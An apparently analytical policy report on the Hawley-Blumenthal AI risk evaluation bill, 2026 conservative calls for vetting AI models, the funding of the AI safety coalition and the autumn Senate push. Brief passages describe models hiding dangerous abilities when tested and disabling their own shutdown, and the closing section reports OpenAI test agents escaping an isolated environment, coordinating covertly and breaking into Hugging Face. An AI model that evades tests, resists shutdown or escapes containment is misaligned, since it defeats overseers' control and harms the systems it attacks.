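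A newer and better model can also rank lower on this measure. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training on a huge body of text. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the bill would not have covered GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship model when Hawley introduced the bill. The bill also leaves open whether post-training counts towards the total, which matters more as companies use more computing power for it.

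By 2026 the leading American models were trained with well over the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Rough outside estimates put the largest at about 10²⁷, ten times the threshold, though their developers have not published figures. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI had expected no new training run of that size until 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the rule for a few extraordinary systems, but by 2030 it would apply to many more models, including ordinary ones. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

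The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law, which is as hard as passing a new bill. In practice, the secretary could do little more than recommend a change, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggested that this procedure would keep the threshold up to date.

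### What developers would have to do

The bill's duties apply to anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Starting to prepare a training run is enough. These developers would have to join an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy and, on request, give the secretary whatever the programme needs. A request could cover:

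- the system's code and model weights;
- the data used to train it;
- the "interface engine", which is probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model;
- details of its design and training.

A developer that did not meet these duties could not deploy the system. A developer that refused to take part or deployed without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum fine and no prison term, unlike the trade and investment bans in the decoupling bill.

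The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the bill sets no starting date for the duties and the ban, so they would apply as soon as it became law. Under a literal reading, a company that kept selling an existing model would break the law by not joining a programme that did not yet exist, and would owe at least $90 million by the time the programme opened. Courts would probably reject that reading, but a company that refused to cooperate for 90 days after the opening would owe the same amount.

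At the minimum rate, such fines are unlikely to hurt the largest companies, though Biometric Update thought they would. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and $90 million is less than 1% of that. The minimum would be hardest on the smallest developers, because a court could impose more but not less, even on a start-up that had only modified a large open-weight model.

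The bill has no preemption clause, so the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would remain in force. This should reassure the governors who fought the moratorium. Companies that want a single national rule would instead have to comply with the federal rule as well as the state laws.

### Taking part without having to pass

Many press accounts describe the bill as requiring government approval of models before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that companies could not deploy a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", and would pay fines for operating without "government clearance". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, described "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update referred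 to "pre-market approvals".

The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval process for models. A developer may deploy its system regardless of the test results, as long as it takes part in the programme and supplies the information the secretary requests.

Government testers might find that a new model can help design a biological weapon and that it hides this ability when it detects a test. The programme would then send the company a formal report with recommended safeguards, and the department could warn Congress. The company could still release the model the next day without violating the bill. Officials would need authority under another law to stop the release.

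Hawley's press release was more accurate, since it described a duty to submit information before deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, also treats the bill as a disclosure law. But a developer would have to disclose information only if the secretary asked for it. Otherwise, it would only have to take part in the evaluation program.

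The bill does not define what counts as taking part in the testing programme. The programme would "offer" tests, so a company might argue that it could join but decline the tests. Supporters at Americans for Responsible Innovation assumed that testing would be compulsory (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). They are probably right in practice, because the department could demand a model's weights and run the tests itself.

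Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework was stricter than the bill and would have required companies to get a licence. Other senators later went further than the bill too. In September 2026, when the two men asked for a vote on it, Senate negotiators were drafting a measure that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

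### Models that stay inside the company

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a new model internally, for example to write software or help train its successor, without triggering the ban. This is a serious omission for anyone worried about loss of control, because a system could start to resist its operators before the company released it.

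MIRI criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. This gap is narrower than the criticism suggests, because the duties to take part and to answer requests do not depend on deployment. The department could demand the weights of a model that only the developer's staff used, and fine the company for refusing. But officials would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill does not require the company to tell them.

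The definition of deployment also leaves room for dispute about online services. ChatGPT users send their questions to OpenAI's computers and never receive the model itself. A company could argue that such a model remains in its custody and has not been deployed. A court would probably reject this argument, because the definition covers providing access and the ban would otherwise not cover most commercial AI. Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words.

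### Classified tests and a plan for later

The programme's tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would try to get around its restrictions at least as skilfully as criminals or hostile governments would. Where feasible, independent experts would also assess the systems.

Much of the testing would be classified, with good reason. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may involve secret knowledge, and a published result could show attackers which model to use. But the bill does not require the department to publish even a summary. Developers would get reports on their own systems, and Congress would get recommendations. Hawley said the bill would leave "the American people" better informed, but that would depend on what officials chose to release.

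Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. If the programme opened on its last permitted day, the department would have only 270 days to test models and learn from the results before the plan was due. The plan would report on dangerous abilities, including whether systems can copy themselves or carry out AI research. It would also recommend standards, certification and licensing, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. The approval system that journalists described could come later, but only if Congress passed another law.

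The secretary would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", "including potential nationalization", meaning government ownership of AI systems or the companies that build them. The bill would not give anyone the power to nationalize them. Reason nonetheless called the provision ominous, while MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. Nationalization would transfer power from Big Tech to whoever was president, which a populist may not find much safer.

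The bill defines superintelligence much less strictly than Geoffrey Miller did at NatCon. Under the bill, a system only has to match people at most tasks, work alone for long periods, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Many researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence. The secretary might therefore have to prepare options much sooner than under Miller's definition.

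The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duty to take part and the ban on deployment have no end date of their own, though courts presumably would not enforce a duty to join a programme that had closed.

### A clause for each motive

The definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes something for each of the three motives behind Hawley's AI politics.

| Type of incident | Motive it addresses |
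|---|---|
| Loss of control; scheming, meaning that an AI system deceives its designers or operators | Fear of catastrophe |
| Risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy turns AI into a weapon | Hostility to China |
| Threat to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid | Hostility to China and fear of catastrophe |
| "Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" | Hostility to Big Tech |

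An attempt to bring about any of these also counts. The bill does not name China, but relies on a federal list of foreign adversaries that includes it. Such a broad definition helps a sponsor attract allies. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill as a way to protect "our national security, our families, and our workforce", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

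Some clauses would be more useful than others. Testers can try to make a model deceive its operators or help with a cyberattack, and record how often they succeed. They cannot establish in a laboratory whether a model will destroy jobs or reduce competition, because that also depends on its price, who buys it and how employers use it. They could measure how many tasks in a given job the model can do, but that would not be enough to forecast unemployment. The clause covering jobs and competition also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", so a strict reader might require harm to all three.

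The definition of loss of control, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. It includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or deviates from its operators' rules. A chatbot that writes 300 words when the limit is 200 would qualify, as would one that disables its own shutdown mechanism. An incident carries no penalty, so trivial errors would not be illegal, but they could fill the department's reports unless officials decided which ones mattered.

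The bill would give China hawks less than its wording suggests. The programme would study whether China could turn an AI system into a weapon, but the bill does not restrict trade, research or investment with China. It would do more for people worried about catastrophe, because the red teams, the work on superintelligence and much of the oversight plan directly address their concern.

The bill's programme would use tests to estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", but the bill does not require anyone to report incidents that actually happen. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before deployment is "not enough" and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards, according to Biometric Update. A duty to report would improve the bill considerably, because some failures appear only once millions of people are using a system.

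### Weights in government hands

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying for its training, and can often remove its safeguards. The bill is partly meant to protect the United States from China, but if the Energy Department collected the weights of every advanced American model, a Chinese spy could steal them all by breaking into one institution.

The bill has no rules on how the department should store weights, how many copies it may make or when it must delete them. It also allows outside experts to assess the systems, so more people could have access. Patrick Coyle, who writes about security legislation, noted in *Review* that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, whether on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request (Coyle, 2025). That law exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a public release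 of weights is unlikely, and sharing between agencies is a more realistic worry.

Supporters can reply that the department has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades. They can also point out that weights are on a list of things a request "may include", so officials could test a model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy. This is a good answer, but it depends on the officials' restraint. An amendment could make testing at the company the normal practice and require officials to give a written reason for taking a copy.

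### Delay and competition with China

Reason argued that the bill would take time and money that companies need to maintain the American lead in AI. It quoted Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Axios noted that the White House was making a similar argument against regulation. By September 2026 Trump was more dismissive. Solender reported that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and noted that Xi Jinping had promised not to stand in AI's way.

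Since a developer does not have to pass a test, it could deploy a model while testing continued. The bill creates no queue for approval, and a company that had prepared its files in advance might lose little time. Some opponents object to the bill because they misread it in the same way as the press accounts did.

Ball's description is still partly right. The bill limits requests to what is "necessary" for the programme, but it sets no deadline for the department to finish making requests. It also gives companies no procedure for challenging a request or getting confirmation that they have complied. An official who disliked a model, or its maker, could keep asking for more training data just before a release, and the company would have to wait or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. Coyle made a similar point when he called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme". His other worry, that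 the bill does not forbid the department to regulate, is less persuasive, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to make binding rules.

Supporters could meet most of this objection by giving the department a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which a developer that had answered the department's first request could proceed. A short delay is easier to defend than an unlimited one because it would be unlikely to decide the competition with China.

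### Money and expertise

The bill gives the department a demanding job and no money for it, as Coyle noted. The department's national laboratories are suited to the work because they operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and employ scientists who know about nuclear weapons and other subjects that a test of dangerous abilities would cover. But the laboratories would still need people who can conduct realistic attacks on AI systems, and AI companies compete for the same people.

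By comparison, a 2026 bill known as GAAIA would authorize $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The bill would also give the center a larger staff role in overseeing independent auditors.

Epoch AI projects that the number of models above the threshold will rise from about 30 to more than 200 in three years. Without enough funding for staff, the department would have to neglect some models or handle requests slowly, causing the delays that critics fear. Supporters can say that Congress normally provides money in separate spending bills and that the plan due after 360 days would recommend further resources. But the department would need money before then, because the plan is supposed to be based on its test results.

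### Chinese open-weight models

As written, the bill covers Chinese developers. It applies to any "person" who makes an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce, and its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system. If DeepSeek published the weights of a model above the threshold for Americans to download, it would have to join the programme or owe the daily fine.

The fine could be hard to collect from DeepSeek, which could ignore an American order if it had no property or staff in the United States. Beijing would probably object to a Chinese company giving its code and data to the department that builds American nuclear weapons. The bill would not force American websites to remove the model, because only a developer can "deploy" a system. However, an American company that substantially modified the model would become a covered developer. The department could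 then fine that company for failing to provide information, even though the company might never have seen the original training data.

The threshold is an even larger obstacle, since the bill would probably not cover the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far below it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek's model, about 3%, and was trained on the same amount of text, its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That figure is a guess based on another company's design, but it implies that K3's training would need roughly six times as much computation to reach the threshold.

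These models are widely used and capable. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that its new model was three to six months behind the leading American models in reasoning. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If government testers found a dangerous ability in an American model in January, a free and untested Chinese model could therefore have it by August.

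Other bills would deal with part of this problem. The decoupling bill would forbid Americans to import the model, but the government would still not know what the model could do. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal rulebook, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, includes a testing programme with the same section headings as Hawley's. A separate part includes a register of foreign AI developers, which would give American officials someone to contact, though a company that only posts free weights online might not bother to register.

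Supporters' best reply is that testing American models would also help the government prepare for Chinese ones. If open-weight models match the best American system about six months later, a classified test showing what that system can do to a power grid would give the grid's operators about that long to repair the weaknesses. This would work even if no Chinese company cooperated, but only if the department shared its results with the operators.

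## The 2026 appeals by Trump allies for vetting AI models

On 15 May 2026, over 60 of Donald Trump's allies sent him a letter calling for an executive order that would stop developers from releasing the most powerful AI models until the government had tested and approved them. The order would be stronger than the testing bill, which had been in committee for more than seven months. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against the large AI companies, organized the letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack.

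### What the letter asks for

The signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The testing bill does not require government approval of these systems. Steve Bannon, who signed the letter, told Axios that it "takes us next level".

The signatories compared frontier AI to nuclear materials, which governments strictly control, and to aircraft, which regulators certify. Regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers broadly agree on what makes one safe, but nobody has a comparable standard for AI models. In the passages published in the press, the signatories don't explain which agency would decide or what tests a model would have to pass.

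Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter as listing threats to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and national defence. These are mostly harms that people could cause with a powerful model, and the list does not include an AI system resisting its own operators. The signatories also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public and wrote that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Someone who distrusts Big Tech could sign the letter without believing that AI might escape human control.

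None of the quoted passages mentions China. The closest thing to a mention is a complaint, summarized in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, that some companies had openly discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. Hawley made a similar complaint about Apple in 2019. The signatories also wrote that America should lead the world in AI, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Opponents of regulation would ask how the country could keep its lead if its companies had to wait for approval, and the published passages contain no answer.

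Around three dozen church leaders signed, making up about half the list. Geoffrey Miller and Michael Toscano, who had both attacked the AI industry at NatCon, signed too. Two signatories came from groups that campaign on AI risk: Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

### A voluntary order in reply

The White House was already considering a review of new models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said on 6 May that officials were studying an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give the government early access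 to their most advanced models.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. A senior official told TechCentral.ie that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, feared that people would abuse the technology and wanted to do everything possible "to stop it ending up in China". For them, hostility to China was a reason for more control over American AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, preferred to let companies volunteer their models. According to Axios, most White House officials believed light regulation was the way to win the AI race, and even those who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

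Trump was due to sign a voluntary order on 21 May, six days after the letter, but called off the signing after David Sacks, by then his former AI czar, passed on the industry's concerns (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, 2026). On 2 June he signed an order that invites developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set 90 days (The Standard, *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Sacks stressed that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

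The signatories therefore got neither compulsory testing nor government approval. They deserve little credit for the voluntary review, because officials were working on it before they sent their letter. Sacks no longer ran AI policy, but his objections influenced Trump more than the letter from over 60 loyal supporters did.

They did not turn against Trump. Humans First welcomed the order while warning that "Big Tech extremists" would not do the right thing voluntarily, and Kremer told the AFP news agency that Trump's "heart and soul is with the American people". Steinhauser tried again on 30 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation were among those who signed the group's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026). It thanked Trump for his "proactive work" and asked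 for an investigation, and for executive action on testing and on "overseeing the release" of dangerous models. This request was vaguer than the approval Steinhauser had demanded in May.

### The October 2025 statement

Bannon had already signed a much more radical demand, a one-sentence statement that FLI published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's movement.

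The researcher Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a proposal to require proper safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. The May letter concerns models that exist or soon will, and would let companies sell any model that passed vetting. A politician could reasonably support either demand and reject the other.

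The statement was also easier to sign because it names no government and no means of enforcement. Sanders could read it as a call for a treaty with Beijing, while Bannon could take it as a warning about Silicon Valley and put off the question of China.

FLI followed it with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. The declaration calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Its endorsers included the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders on the right, and the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America on the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

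### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both men attacked the power of technology billionaires. Sanders complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon said the companies wanted to keep the profits while the public bore the risks, including the cost of future bailouts.

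The two men disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to pass laws and planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence the following week. Bannon preferred that the president act because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". His concern about delay was reasonable, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

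But Bannon's approach depended on a president who had dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax the day before. It is also unclear which existing law would let a president stop an American company from releasing a model at home. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the administration has applied export controls to models it considers dangerous, but such controls mainly govern what leaves the country. An order is also easy to undo. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report their safety tests. A law would last longer, but Sanders would need the votes of many Republicans who share House Speaker Mike Johnson's view. Johnson was open to some rules that day but rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race".

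Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders and Bannon made nearly opposite proposals on China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who had demanded a "hard decoupling" at NatCon, wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He wanted to stop China from getting American chips, including through the black market, and from stealing American technology.

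Bannon's order of action responds to the fear of losing the race. If China could not build advanced AI without American chips and technology, the United States could slow down safely. But the best Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones, and a blockade would take effect gradually. In the meantime, China could use the models and chips it already had. Sanders's treaty could also cover those existing models and chips, but only if China agreed to it and each side could check that the other was complying.

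The United States could combine the two proposals by offering chips in exchange for a pause, but neither man suggested this. Trump had come closer to Sanders's position in May, when he said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

The day after the event, several groups from the alliance, including FLI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders with Common Cause, Public Citizen and other progressive or consumer groups (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add stricter rules. Their letter, which does not mention China, describes the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", stronger language than anything quoted from the May letter.

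Humans First is not among the organizations that signed. A month later it published an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Progressives would probably accept the export controls more easily than the visa restrictions. Steinhauser and Toscano had both signed Kremer's letter in May. The organizations they led were now working with the left on a bill, while Kremer was trying to make AI safety fit the rest of Trump's agenda.

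### Who organizes and pays for the alliance

FLI organized the October statement, the March declaration and the September event. It also publishes *Christianity in the Age of AI*, a letter to Trump from evangelical leaders including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. The leaders believe that God placed Trump in office "for such a time as this". Since launching a programme for digital media, FLI has paid for 30 projects about AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

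Humans First began at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that works on catastrophic risk. Joe Allen, a writer on Bannon's *War Room*, discussed the idea with the center's leaders in 2025. Transformer found that in January 2026 two people from the center incorporated what became Humans First. The center lent the new group money, which Kremer said it had not yet repaid. She would not disclose the amount, and Humans First did not answer a question about other funders.

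The group began with progressive and conservative wings. In April it became purely conservative, with Kremer as its chair. Kremer said that the left and right speak to their supporters differently, and that hers would not trust a group officially tied to the other side. Allen, who wanted a movement outside party politics, left the group.

Steinhauser, also a former Tea Party organizer, had recommended Kremer for the conservative wing, so his Alliance for Secure AI helped shape Humans First but did not run it. Transformer's account covers the Center for AI Safety's finances in some detail but does not name the alliance's donors.

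The campaign sums on both sides are much larger. Most of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Known backers | Activity and reported sums |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | Raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic; linked to separate committees for Republicans and Democrats who want AI safeguards |
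| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency investor | Spent nearly $2 million supporting Alex Bores in New York |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Campaigns against strict AI rules; a subsidiary spent more than $4.4 million targeting Bores |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | Try to shape AI policy in Texas and California |

The fundraising figures come from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and those for Larsen and Meta come from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that uses federal filings, reported that Public First Action spent $602,208 supporting him. It also reported that the ads against him criticized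 his former job at Palantir and accused him of enabling deportations. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale helped fund those ads.

The technology critic Molly White told Michigan Public that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". This is awkward for the populists, because Humans First had campaigned for politicians to refuse money from AI companies, and the largest known donation to the pro-regulation side came from one. A Republican who wants safeguards may still need Anthropic's money to win a primary against a candidate backed by OpenAI's investors.

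### The charge that the movement is manufactured

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, made the charge at length in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. An "astroturf" campaign poses as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people, and "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophe. Schachtel argued that they had founded Humans First and recruited Allen to make their ideas acceptable to conservatives. Sacks and Elon Musk shared the essay in March, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

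Sacks had made a broader version of the charge the previous November, blaming a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The administration took up the charge in September 2026 with an online meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

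The facts about Humans First's origins support Schachtel. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. (Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.) Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Moskovitz had not given the center money for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. "I'm not for sale," she said. But the center's loan was still outstanding, and "several years" overstates the gap if the last known grants date from about 2024.

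Other critics were less careful. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien presented Humans First as having retreated from an "America First" position to a nonpartisan one, but the group had called itself nonpartisan first and adopted the "America First" position later. The article had better support for its point that the group used Action Network, an online organizing platform that serves progressive causes.

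None of this shows that the conservatives involved are insincere. Allen told NBC that nobody had recruited him as a front or could tell him what to say, and he had been writing against transhumanism for years. Bannon had a large audience and his own reasons to attack AI companies before Humans First existed. Transformer's reporter visited a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that Humans First had co-hosted as part of a national day of action against data centres. More than 30 people turned out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of them knew more about Humans First than its name.

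The protest also shows a weakness in the alliance. Donors who fear human extinction helped create the organization, while its local supporters want to stop a data centre. They can work together as long as both oppose the AI companies, but if a company moved its data centre elsewhere, that would satisfy the residents of Kenilworth without making any model safer. Schachtel's charge is more accurate about the group's early organization than about the public anger the group is using.

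### What Republican voters think

Republican voters are about as uneasy about AI as Democrats. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Kremer cites a later poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted "regulatory guardrails". Transformer reports both results but does not give the later poll's question or sample.

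The term "guardrails" is so broad that a parent who wants age checks on chatbots would say yes, and so would someone who wants the government to approve every frontier model. Support for the May letter's main demand is therefore probably well below 77%. Pew's question measures how people feel about AI in general and does not mention testing or slowing development.

Voters say they worry mostly about AI's effects on everyday life. Fortune (2026) reported that majorities of Republicans fear its effects on jobs, education and children's mental health. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its AI concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This finding is more believable because Seismic endorsed FLI's March declaration and would have preferred a different answer. But a ranking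 doesn't measure how strong each fear is, so people may take existential risk seriously and still rank it last.

*The Influence Machine* cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% a year earlier. The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from researchers that dominated the news in September. It covered Americans in general, and its question didn't separate fear of extinction from fear of losing a job.

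Data centres may put more pressure on Trump than any of these polls. Companies often build them in rural areas, and he won 69% of the rural vote in 2024. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, told AFP that the centres were feeding resentment among people who already felt ignored, but she saw only "simmering roots" of a backlash so far.

Trump and Johnson both argue that rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. None of these polls asked Republicans to choose between stricter safety rules and staying ahead. Many who want guardrails might change their minds if they thought China would benefit, so the polls don't measure how many would still side with Kremer once the president made that argument.

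## The autumn 2026 push for a Senate vote

The testing bill had been in committee for almost ten months when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gave its sponsors a new argument. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the law firm DWT (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. AI companies also disclosed other break-ins, including some into government websites. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten humanity's existence.

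### The sponsors' letter and the Republican reply

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September to ask for a vote on their bill. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported. Neither senator had mentioned loss of control when they announced the bill a year earlier, so the break-ins had changed their argument for it.

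Hawley was more modest with reporters, telling them that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This was a sensible approach to Republicans who did not want to cross the president, because it presented the bill as making his officials' work permanent. But it also gave those Republicans an excuse to leave the matter to the officials.

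Trump had already answered on 14 September, when he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", like the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He also found it odd that an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. Hawley is also suspicious of the companies, but he thinks they want regulation so that they can write it themselves.

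Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before it left for a six-week recess that ended after the election. He said that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its edge over China. The testing bill contains no moratorium, so that objection did not apply to it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor.

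Republican leaders in the Senate were less dismissive but offered Hawley little support. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and wasn't sure that even this would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any AI measure to be ready for a vote in the time available. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, rejected Trump's word "hoax". But he wanted the industry to regulate itself first, and thought Congress could turn some of the industry's rules into law later. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, although the subject was dominating the news.

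Johnson objected to the principle of slowing AI down, while Thune and Barrasso mainly cited a lack of time and agreement. Hawley could hope for more of both in a later session. But the Senate did not vote on the testing bill that autumn, and Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee had the bill, was helping Thune with the rival measure.

### A "morally binding" accord

Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors on 29 September, and the executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call reported that the document made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and described "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that broke them would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

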